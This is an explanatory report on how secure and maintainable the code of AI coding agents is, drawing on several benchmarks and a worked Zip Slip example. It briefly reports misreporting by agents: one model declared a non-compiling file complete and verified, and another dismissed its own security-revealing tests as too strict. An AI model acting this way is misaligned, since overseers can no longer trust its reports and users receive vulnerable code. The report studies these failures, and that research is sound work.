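# Whether AI coding agents write secure, well-designed software or only make features work

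## What a coding agent does and what its work is judged by

A coding agent is software, built around a large language model, that carries out programming tasks described in ordinary language. It reads existing code, edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until the model signals that the task is done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Coding agents grew out of completion tools, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, for the programmer to accept or reject. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI coding tools on six levels of autonomy. At the lower levels, a person approves every suggestion or every set of edits. At the "autonomous agent" level, a person approves only the finished result.

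*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. The code these agents write usually works, but it may not be secure or easy to change a year later, and the person who asked for it often cannot tell by using it.

### One run, from task to pull request

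Suppose a company keeps its documents on an internal website, and someone gives an agent this task: "Let users upload a ZIP archive and add the documents in it to the library." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the program around the model, known as the harness, adds standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use and a description of the working environment to such a request. Many projects also keep an instruction file, typically CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, for conventions that should apply in every session.

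The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot access the disk itself. The harness checks the request against its permissions, the operating system runs the command, and the harness adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. In an example from lecture slides at UT Austin, a test report reading "2 failed, 14 passed" becomes more text for the model to work from. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness eventually condenses the older part into a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost at that point. These could include a security requirement that the user mentioned only once, at the start.

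In a typical run on the ZIP task, the agent first searches for the code that already handles single uploads. It reads that code and a few neighbouring files, writes a new function, and runs the project's tests, perhaps with some new ones of its own. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which edits the code and runs the tests again. Anthropic divides this work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the phases blend into one another.

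The run ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool request, without outside confirmation that the work is complete. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent "hands back something it believes works". It can believe this on very little evidence. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro declared a file complete and verified, although no build had succeeded and the file did not compile.

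A coding agent usually produces a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can review before merging it into the main code. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the agent researches the repository, plans and edits on a branch, a separate line of development, before any pull request exists. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to check the result thoroughly. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it. This safeguard depends on a reviewer who can read code, but Jha and colleagues point out that people with little programming knowledge now build whole applications through conversation with AI and may have difficulty spotting vulnerabilities in them.

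### Three qualities that can come apart

Functional correctness means that the code does what the task asked, as judged by tests of its behaviour. Security means the absence of vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. Maintainability is how easily people or agents can later understand, change and extend the code without breaking it. Here is a constructed answer to the ZIP task, in the programming language Python, that has the first quality and lacks the other two:

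```python
def import_archive(archive_path, root):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive_path) as archive:
        for entry in archive.infolist():
            if entry.is_dir():
                continue
            target = os.path.join(root, entry.filename)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            data = archive.read(entry)
            with open(target, "wb") as f:
                f.write(data)
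            if target.endswith(".txt"):
                text = data.decode("utf-8")
                search_index.add(target, text[:80], text)
            elif target.endswith(".html"):
                text = strip_tags(data.decode("utf-8"))
                search_index.add(target, text[:80], text)
```

The function goes through the files in the archive, writes each one into the document directory (`root`) and adds its text to the site's search index. It does this correctly for an ordinary archive containing a text file and a web page. A test that uploads such an archive and searches for a word from one of the documents will pass.

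The security flaw is in the line that computes `target`. A ZIP archive records a name for every file, and whoever makes the archive chooses the names. A name may contain `../`, which means "go up one directory". If the documents are in `/srv/app/documents`, an entry named `../settings.py` overwrites `/srv/app/settings.py`, the application's settings file, which contains code that the server will run. The mistake is common enough to have a nickname, Zip Slip. Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal* notes that Java's standard ZIP library does not check entry names either. *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, from Snyk, a company that sells code-security tools, shows the same unchecked joining of directory and name in a few lines of Java.

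The design problem is that one loop unpacks, stores, extracts text and indexes. Supporting Word files would mean adding a third branch and a third copy of the indexing line. If the index later needs an author's name, someone has to find and change every copy. A table that pairs each file type with a small text-extracting function would confine most such changes to one place. These problems become apparent only when a later request arrives. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a code-search tool that first has to handle only Python files. A version with Python-specific logic throughout passes its first tests just as well as one with a general interface for parsers. The difference appears when the specification adds JavaScript and C++, and again when it adds Go, Rust and Java.

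Fixing one fault leaves the other in place. Checking that each resolved path lies inside the document directory closes the security hole but leaves the loop tangled. A clean rewrite, with one function per file type, can still join the directory and the entry name without checking the resulting path.

Real runs show the same split. Wu and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a Java service that imports settings from a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a text format for configuration. The model Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven other files and wrote a 207-line class. The usual build tool could not reach the network, so the agent compiled the project another way, then wrote its own checks. These showed that the service reported a corrupt archive as a successful but empty import. The agent fixed the fault, expanded its checks from 27 to 33 and submitted after about 19 minutes. Its code passed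 all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests, but all four of their hidden attacks succeeded. The attacks exploited the YAML parser rather than Zip Slip. In its default mode, the parser creates whatever Java object an uploaded file names, including objects that write to the server's disk. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode on the same task and passed every test. Kimi-K3 tested carefully for accidental faults, but none of its 33 checks tried malicious input.

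### What CWE, exploit tests and static analysis can establish

Claims about the security of code rest mostly on three instruments, and they support conclusions of different strength.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of numbered types of weakness. The American non-profit MITRE created it in 2006, and it now has nearly 1,000 entries. The importer's flaw belongs under CWE-22, path traversal. Each entry describes a kind of mistake, so researchers can use CWE to count the same type of weakness across languages and projects. An entry doesn't show whether a given program has the weakness or how much damage the weakness would do there. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific flaw in a specific product receives a separate CVE identifier once it is publicly known.

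An exploit test attacks the running program and records whether the attack succeeds. For the importer, the test would upload an archive containing `../settings.py` and check whether the settings file had changed. The program passes if the attack fails. A successful attack almost proves that the program is vulnerable, but a pass is much weaker evidence of security because it shows only that one attack failed. Suppose the agent had added a filter that deletes the first `../` from every name. The test archive would then unpack harmlessly and the program would pass, but an attacker could still overwrite the settings file by writing `../../settings.py`, since the filter removes only one `../`. The absolute name `/srv/app/settings.py` would also work, because Python's path-joining function discards the directory in front of an absolute name. MITRE's *CWE-22* documents this filter as a known bad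 repair. It also documents another, a check that a path begins with the permitted directory, which `/safe_dir/../important.dat` satisfies. For this reason, Sun and colleagues treat exploit results as an upper bound on how secure a program is.

The tests themselves can be faulty. When Wu and colleagues examined an existing collection of security tests, they found many that only searched the source text for a keyword from the official fix, so a vulnerable program could pass if a comment contained that keyword. They rewrote the tests to attack the program from outside. Each new test had to reject the vulnerable version, accept the repaired one, and still reject the vulnerable version when the repair was pasted in as comments. A security score alone can also mislead, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. The functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks whose code passes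 both the functional tests and the security tests, is more informative.

Static analysis inspects source code for known bad patterns without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, has a C# rule for exactly the importer's mistake, titled *Arbitrary file access during archive extraction ("Zip Slip")*. Static analysis covers lines that no test executes, and it is easy to repeat on every change. But a warning may be a false alarm, since the surrounding code can make the pattern harmless, and a clean report means only that no rule matched. Some flaws have no pattern to match. If the company wants the legal department's documents hidden from everyone else and the importer adds them to a search index that all staff can use, no line of code looks wrong, because the code never included the access rule.

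Maintainability has no equivalent of the exploit test. Researchers either count features of the source code that tend to accompany maintenance problems, such as duplicated lines and oversized functions, or ask for new functionality and see what breaks.

### What the training rewards

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming, the check is very often a set of tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describe building such tasks from GitHub pull requests that fixed a problem. They remove the fix, keep the tests that came with it, and reward the agent if its own fix passes them. *CodeMidas* (2026) generates the tests automatically and uses their results as the reward, without a learned judge of quality.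 The importer described above would receive the full reward under such a scheme. The Qwen Team acknowledge that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent", and they add other signals, including scoring rubrics and user feedback. Wu and colleagues conjecture that training on tests could explain why agents leave some kinds of flaw open, but they did not test this.

### Three claims to test

The dispute over agent-written code runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

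Coding agents sometimes meet requirements that a task leaves unstated, although the most common complaint about them is that they neglect these. Researchers test this by describing only the desired function and then checking whether the code meets the unstated requirements too. Wu and colleagues had six models rebuild a service that attaches storage drives by running a system command, from a specification that never mentioned security. Two models built the command as a single string for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so a semicolon in a stored path could let an attacker run a second command. The other four passed the arguments as a list, which prevents this, and Claude Fable 5 gave that reason without being prompted. How often agents meet unstated requirements, and which kinds they miss, is still an open question.

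Defenders of the tools reply that agents do careful work when asked. The obvious test is to repeat the same tasks with a request for security or good design added. The wording of that request matters. Anyone can write "Make it secure," but a user must already know about the Zip Slip vulnerability to write "Reject any entry whose resolved path lies outside the document directory." If only the second kind of request works, the user still has to do the hard part.

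The third claim is that agents' work is no worse than that of human developers under ordinary conditions, meaning deadlines, vague requests and no security specialist at hand. This is the hardest of the three to test, because most benchmarks include no human attempts at the same tasks. Wu and colleagues built theirs from vulnerabilities in real projects, so each task is one where a developer's code had already gone wrong. A poor score shows that agents make known kinds of mistakes, but not whether a hurried programmer would have done better. Orlanski and colleagues do compare the design of agents' code with that of human code, using 473 open-source Python repositories, but the people who wrote those were not working to the same specifications. The first and third claims could both be true, since human developers may neglect unstated requirements just as often. Even if agents and people make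 errors at the same rate per line, an agent that writes several times as much code creates more risk because it leaves several times as many flaws.

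## How often working code is also secure

The Last Secure Code Benchmark (Wu et al., October 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 programming tasks. Most of the code worked, but most of the working code was open to attack. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure for 25.1% of the tasks. Top scores in other studies range from 13% to 73%, depending on the tasks and on what counts as a flaw.

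### From 150 vulnerabilities to 450 tasks

Each task is based on software that once had a known vulnerability and for which a fix exists. Of the 150 cases, 115 come from public vulnerability records. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. The cases cover seven languages and 21 of the 25 weakness types on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous. To make the set harder than average, Wu and colleagues ranked the public cases by project size and by how many files and lines the fix changed, then chose the hardest in each language.

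For each case, they removed the code that had contained the vulnerability and asked an agent to rewrite it, in tasks of three sizes. A function task leaves gaps in an existing file (median 94 missing lines), a file task removes whole files (median 480 lines), and a repository task removes a large part of the project, or all of a small one (median 2,480 lines). The same vulnerability is possible at every size, so the results also show whether an agent that avoids it once does so consistently.

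The specifications describe what the code should do and leave out security. Qwen3.8-Max, a model from Alibaba, drafted them from the vulnerable code without access to the repair. A second agent running the same model could see the repair and rewrote any clause that gave it away or required the flaw. The experts then reviewed every clause again. Without this step, the benchmark could have been unfair, because an agent cannot write secure code while following a specification that requires a vulnerability. An empty submission also had to fail both the functional and the security tests.

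Each task has on average about 11 functional tests and seven security tests, which try to exploit the code. The agent sees none of them. Each agent had one attempt per task, with no internet access and nobody to answer questions, so the results describe unreviewed first drafts. All six models ran at their highest reasoning setting, five of them in Claude Code and GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex. Some of the authors work for Alibaba, whose model was used to help write the test and was also evaluated on it. That model finished third, and Wu and colleagues saw no sign that its use in writing the test had improved its result.

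### What the six agents achieved

Wu and colleagues report the functional-and-secure rate alongside two simpler ones: the functional rate, which is the share of tasks whose code passes the functional tests, and the security rate, the share whose code passes the security tests. Claude Fable 5's 450 attempts divide like this:

| | Passed the security tests | Failed the security tests |
|---|---|---|
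| **Passed the functional tests** | 113 | 297 |
| **Failed the functional tests** | 1 | 39 |

Its functional rate is (113 + 297) / 450, or 91.1%. Its security rate is (113 + 1) / 450, or 25.3%, and its functional-and-secure rate is 113 / 450, or 25.1%. Someone who accepts code as soon as it works would accept 410 of the 450 programs, and 297 of those 410, or 72.4%, are vulnerable.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
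|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% |

The order at the top means little, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are only two tasks apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a low functional-and-secure rate mainly because its code fails more often. The last column shows that its working code is about as secure as GLM-5.3's. Kimi-K3 has the highest functional rate of the six but the least secure working code, so a buyer who chose an agent by its ability to complete tasks could easily pick it.

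A model's success at one size did not reliably predict its success at another. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure solutions for all three versions of a task in 18 of the 150 cases (12%), and no other model did so in more than 12. In 57 cases, none of the six models wrote a secure solution at any size. The models differed somewhat in which flaws they avoided, and for 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one model wrote a secure solution.

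Taking more steps on a task did not help much either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps on average, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and secured fewer tasks. Wu and colleagues compared secure and insecure solutions of the same size from the same model and found that most models took about the same number of steps on both. Security usually depended on how the agent first chose to write a line, and its later checks seldom changed that choice.

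Agents produced working code less often on larger tasks, but the rate at which their code was both functional and secure did not consistently fall. For GPT-5.6-Sol, that rate rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that when an agent fills a gap, the surrounding code tends to lead it to reproduce the original design, whereas an agent building a module can choose its own checks. The rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, largely because less of its code worked, and by one to three percentage points for two other models, although Wu and colleagues describe it as flat or rising with task size for every model.

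### Local checks and unstated policies

The overall rate hides large differences between kinds of flaw. Wu and colleagues sort the weaknesses into eight families and combine the results of all six models:

| Weakness family | Example of the mistake | Cases | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading past the end of a list | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Writing an uploaded file outside its directory | 24 | 24.3% |
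| Injection | Running a user's text as a command | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Creating whatever object an uploaded file names | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | Showing one customer another's records | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Accepting a value the program should refuse | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Fetching any address a user supplies, even a private one | 7 | 2.4% |
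| Information exposure | Printing a password in a report | 8 | 0.7% |

The figure for information exposure amounts to one secure solution in 144 attempts, and the figure for server-side request forgery to three in 126. Both families are small, but the failures are too consistent to be chance. Nearly 90% of the code in both families worked, so the agents could usually handle the tasks apart from security.

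According to Wu and colleagues, agents do best where the defence is a local check that a careful programmer would include anyway when writing that code. One of their examples comes from libheif, a library that reads image files. Some of these files define an image by pointing to another one, and the agent had to write the code that follows the pointers. A malformed file may contain no pointers. Five of the six models wrote code that handles this case. GPT-5.6-Sol's code took the first pointer without checking that there was one, and the program crashed on every malformed file. Qwen3.8-Max, whose solution passed all nine security tests, never discussed malformed files while working on the task, but its loop stops when the list of pointers is empty.

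To write a secure version of the YAML importer described earlier, from the deserialization family, a programmer also has to know that the library's default call is dangerous. The specification required the program to parse each file in an uploaded archive "as YAML into a mapping" but didn't say how. Kimi-K3's version, which passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests, used the default call, `new Yaml().load(text)`. In three of the attacks, an entry in the archive named a Java class that writes files, and a marker file appeared on the server. In the fourth, an entry made the server contact a machine that the testers controlled. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 wrote the same call and failed the same four tests. The two models that passed built the parser with `SafeConstructor`, an option that rejects such entries and adds very little code.

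In the bottom rows of the table, the missing defence is a policy on who may do or see what, which the specification never states. LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server, lets users supply the address of a model catalogue. An address beginning with `file://` refers to the server's own disk. The specification required the agent to remove that prefix, follow any links to the real location and read the file. All six models did so, but none checked that the file was inside the directory meant for model files. GPT-5.6-Sol worked on the task for about 33 minutes, built the project and tested it on its own files. It passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests, one of which tried to read `/etc/passwd`, the server's list of user accounts.

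Another case involves syft, a tool that lists the components inside a piece of software. One section of its settings holds the password for a signing key. GLM-5.3 followed the convention used in the neighbouring sections and finished in under five minutes. With its code, syft printed the password in its diagnostic output and in the component list, which users publish. All six models made this mistake. While checking its work, Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the section appeared in the component list. The official fix changes two labels so that the program can still read the password but no longer prints it.

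An agent could have met the syft specification without exposing the password. Someone could blame the specification because it required the settings section to appear in both outputs, but the repaired version hides a single field and still passes every functional test. The LocalAI problem was harder to infer from the code. Nothing inside the function shows which files a stranger may read, whereas a field named "password" is a strong hint that its value should be hidden.

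The distinction between checks and policies fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. In the injection family, agents avoided operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts, but avoided code injection, in which the program runs a user's text as program code, in only 4.9%. Access control depends on policies, yet its rate of 18.3% is not far below the rate for injection. The mix of families explains much of the variation between languages. Agents produced functional and secure code for 30.0% of tasks in C and 10.4% in PHP, but nearly all the C cases concern memory safety.

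The experts read 20 failed runs from each model to find out why agents fail. Kimi-K3 treated the specification as a complete list of requirements, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. GLM-5.3 tended to choose the permissive option where the specification was ambiguous. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original public code from memory, including the vulnerability. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts. Because some failures came from memorized code, agents might do better on private software they have never seen. The 35 Java tasks came from company code, and agents secured only 17.8% of them, but these tasks also include many of the flaws that agents seldom avoid in any language.

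### What other studies found

Researchers began asking this question when AI tools could only complete a few lines. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on short programs in C and Python, judging the results with CodeQL and their own inspection. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, about 40% of the security-relevant completions were vulnerable. BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues released in 2025, tests complete server applications with attacks written by experts. In tasks that involve converting ZIP archives, for example, the tests check whether an attacker can overwrite or delete files on the server.

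*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, the benchmark most similar to the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Its 186 Python tasks come from open-source projects that average 236,000 lines of code. Each task asks for a feature that a human developer once implemented with a vulnerability, and covers one or more of 79 CWE types. The functional and security tests come from the projects. People checked every security test and revised those that depended on the details of the official fix.

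Zhao and colleagues tested four models from 2025 in three agent programs. The open-source program SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the most working code. Its solutions were functional 57.0% of the time but both functional and secure only 11.8% of the time, so about 79% of the working solutions had the vulnerability. The highest functional-and-secure rate was 12.9%, for SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. The rates were this low even though the agents had received a short, general reminder to consider security.

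One solution had such a flaw in a function that checks passwords at login in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version does the same amount of work even if an account has no usable password, but Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker who timed the responses could find out which usernames exist.

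Newer models write working code far more often than earlier ones. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, who gave 200 tasks to two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks came from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short snippets. The models solved 83% to 95% of them, against 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw being tested. Checkmarx, which sells application-security products, paid for the study and states that it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Its own report, *The Weather Report*, presents the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers, but most of the working code was vulnerable under either interpretation.

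In several runs that Kabanov examined, the model's planning notes included the correct defence, but its code did not. Wu and colleagues instead suspect that models lack some of the necessary knowledge. Both explanations can be true for different flaws. For example, a model may know how to keep a file inside a directory but forget to do it, whereas no model in the syft runs mentioned that the value was a password.

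Veracode, another seller of code-security tools, has published results since July 2025. In the test described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment describing it, with no mention of security, and Veracode's own scanner inspects the result. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. The test covers single answers from a model, not the work of an agent that explores a project and runs its tests. Veracode reports whether the code has valid syntax but not how often it works, so its scores don't show how often code is both working and secure.

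The average security pass rate was 55% in spring 2026. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put it at 56% in July, with GPT-5.5 first at 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Results again varied widely by type of flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) gives October pass rates of 87.4% for weak cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection (adding an attacker's commands to a database query), 18% for cross-site scripting (making a web page run an attacker's script) and 12.6% for log injection (putting false entries into a program's records).

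### Why the figures differ

The gap between Veracode's 73% and Wu and colleagues' 25.1% seems to come from differences in the tasks rather than an error in either study. Models avoid SQL injection in 83.7% of Veracode's tasks, but in the Last Secure Code Benchmark only 23.7% of the working code from SQL-injection tasks is secure. For cross-site scripting, Veracode's rate is the lower one, at 18% compared with 34.7% of working code in the benchmark. Because each rate depends heavily on the tasks used, neither study establishes a general rate at which AI writes SQL injection.

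The way tasks were selected explains part of this. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues include a task only if a developer on a real project wrote insecure code at that point. Veracode's tasks only have to allow both a secure and an insecure solution, and for a short database query the secure one is a textbook pattern that sends the user's text separately from the command. Real projects often contain cases that this pattern does not cover. For example, a query can send values this way but not column names, so a program that lets users choose how to sort a table needs another defence. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has only eight SQL-injection cases, and they do not report how many are of this kind.

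The surrounding code can also make secure code harder or easier to write. In a large project, the agent has to trace where data comes from and where it ends up, possibly across many files. But the project may already contain a function that makes text safe for display, which the agent can find and use. A model completing an isolated function has no such help. Veracode attributes the low scores for cross-site scripting and log injection to the difficulty of following data through a program, and repeats its earlier remark that such analysis "is difficult even for humans".

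The methods used to judge security also bias the results in different directions. False alarms could make Veracode's failure rates too high, since an isolated function has no surrounding code that could show a suspicious pattern to be harmless. Flaws that match none of the scanner's rules make the rates too low. The security tests in the two repository benchmarks mainly concern the one vulnerability that each task was built around, so code that avoids it counts as secure even if it has a different one. The 25.1% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of Claude Fable 5's code that had no serious flaw of any kind.

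Commercial interests also deserve some weight, though they do not explain the differences. Veracode judges the code with a product it sells, and Vonk notes that Veracode's October post recommends a mid-range model with its scanner over a top model without one. Checkmarx also benefits from bad news about AI code. Academic researchers have less reason to exaggerate, and their benchmark rates for code that is both functional and secure are lower than Veracode's pass rates. The problem is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing, even without either company's figures.

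### Whether newer models do better

Newer models clearly write more code that works. Evidence that the working code has become more secure is much weaker.

Zhao and colleagues tested two generations of Google's Gemini on the SusVibes tasks. In SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 18.3% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.1%. The functional-and-secure rate also roughly doubled, from 6.5% to 12.9%, but the secure share of the working code stayed at about 35%. The newer model produced a larger number of secure programs because it produced more working programs overall. On tasks that all four models in the study could solve, Gemini 3 Pro's secure share averaged 21.4% across the three agent programs, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

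The July 2026 study's functional-and-secure rates of 24% to 36% are two to three times Claude 4 Sonnet's 11.8% on SusVibes. Some of that increase comes from the higher functional rate rather than better security, and some may come from the study's inclusion of short snippets. In one of the two benchmarks, the model that wrote the most correct code had the worst security.

Veracode's series should be the best evidence on this question, because the company has kept its method the same. Its average barely moved between July 2025 and July 2026, so the six-point jump in October stands out. Vonk gives two reasons for caution. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the average may have risen because stronger models joined the list. Results also improved noticeably for only one type of flaw, cross-site scripting, from 15% to 18%. If the four flaw types count equally, that adds less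 than one point to the average.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Vonk calculated that the 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the pass rates for the four types of flaw average only 50.4%. The spring edition has a similar discrepancy. Each type of flaw has 20 of the 80 tasks, so the four rates should average close to the overall 55%, but they average 49%. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the overall figures, but Vonk found no explanation in the October material.

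The record score is also less impressive than the announcement implies. Veracode says the 73% score broke a previous high of 68%. But Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) acknowledges that the leader had fallen back since then. The best result therefore rose by one point in a year, which is less than one task on a test of 80.

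The typical model may have caught up somewhat with the best, which would still help the many people who do not use the top-ranked one. There is less evidence about how the newest models behave in real projects. Wu and colleagues tested neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor any GPT-6 model, and Veracode's tests of short functions are a poor substitute for tests that use repositories and exploits.

### The missing rate for ordinary work

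None of these studies measures how often coding agents introduce vulnerabilities in everyday programming. They all use tasks where a particular flaw is possible, and the repository benchmarks use tasks where it has already occurred. Most requests to a coding agent are probably less risky, since changes like rewording a button or correcting a sum in a report seldom give an attacker anything to exploit.

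The share of ordinary tasks that offer such an opportunity is missing, and it strongly affects how often an agent's working code is vulnerable. Claude Fable 5's working code was vulnerable in 72% of the tasks where a serious mistake is likely. At that rate, if one request in 20 is of that kind, about 3.6% of an agent's working changes will contain such a flaw. If one in three is, as might be true of a team that builds login systems and file uploads, the figure is 24%. The severity of the flaws also matters, but a pass rate doesn't reflect it, since a forged log entry and a server that runs an attacker's commands each count as one failure.

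## Whether the design holds up when the code is extended

When agents extend their own programs in stages, the code usually becomes more tangled and repetitive. Agents also tend to do worse on code that an agent wrote than on code that a person wrote. Whether poor design causes this is less certain, and an experiment in which people did the later work found no clear difference.

### Why a single task hides poor design

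Most tests of coding agents end before the code has to be extended, which is when design begins to matter. In Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), models build web applications from scratch. Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmark with 83.52% on 3 December 2026. That score measures only the finished application, not how hard it would be to change.

In benchmarks based on existing repositories, human developers have already divided the program into files and functions, and the agent only has to fit a change into their structure. As Orlanski and colleagues point out, the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own early decisions.

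One way to avoid this problem is to judge the design directly. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also considers a judge's score and task-specific design preferences. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 dropped less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, so which model looks best depends on the rate used. But a judge's disapproval doesn't prove that the code is hard to change, which someone can only find out by changing it.

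### Agents that extend their own code

SlopCodeBench, the benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, consists of 36 programs that grow in three to eight stages each, 196 stages in all. One program manages changes to a database. At first it only has to create tables and add or remove columns. Later stages require data conversion, then links between tables and a way to undo changes, and finally support for changes that depend on one another.

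The agent starts in an empty folder. At each later stage it receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but none of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe commands, inputs and outputs, and the agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests or their results. The standard instruction is to produce a complete solution, with no mention of quality.

Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates. The strict rate counts a stage only if the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones, so one early mistake that the agent never repairs makes every later stage fail. The isolated rate leaves out the tests from earlier stages, and the core rate covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example. The rates are low partly because the researchers excluded problems that leading agents could solve in one go.

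### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also calculate two measures of design from the source code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions already too complex. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. Each function *f* has a complexity mass, where SLOC is its number of lines of source code:

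mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

The square root keeps sheer length from dominating the result. Erosion is then a ratio of two sums:

erosion = (total mass of the functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

Suppose the ZIP importer from the first section has grown into a program of three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import_archive` | 14 | 64 | 14 × 8 = 112 |
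| `add_to_index` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `strip_tags` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only `import_archive` is above the limit, so erosion is 112 / 144, or 0.78. Suppose a programmer moves six of its 13 decisions into a new function. The two functions then have CCs of 8 and 7, so erosion falls to zero, although the program still makes the same decisions. Splitting large functions can therefore lower erosion whether or not it makes the code easier to follow.

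Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines) ÷ (all lines)

The researchers wrote 137 search patterns for this purpose. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, gives examples on its results page, *SlopCode Bench*, such as code that picks the smaller of two numbers by hand when Python's built-in `min` would do. A line that qualifies in several ways counts once. If 20 of the importer's 105 lines match a pattern and 15 are duplicates, with five lines in both groups, verbosity is 30 / 105, or 0.29.

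### How the code changed over time

Orlanski and colleagues compared 15 models, and none solved every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with a strict rate of 14.8% (29 of 196 stages). Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate 66.8%, so it usually built the main behaviour but then failed on less obvious cases or broke something that had worked before. Across all models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

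Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of 10 or more grew from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. Most of the added verbosity came from copied code, whose share of the total nearly doubled, while wasteful patterns became hardly more common.

The program "forge", which manages computing resources from the command line, shows how this happens. Claude Opus 4.7 at first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but by the eighth stage it had replaced the tool with its own loop. The loop handled seven options, each of which users can type in two forms, such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. Each form had its own branch, which made 14 nearly identical branches with no shared function. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its CC from 13 to 92, which multiplied its complexity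 mass by almost 18.

The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the 473 human repositories that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison averaged 0.34 and 0.19. Popularity made little difference among the human repositories, with hobby projects scoring about the same as major frameworks.

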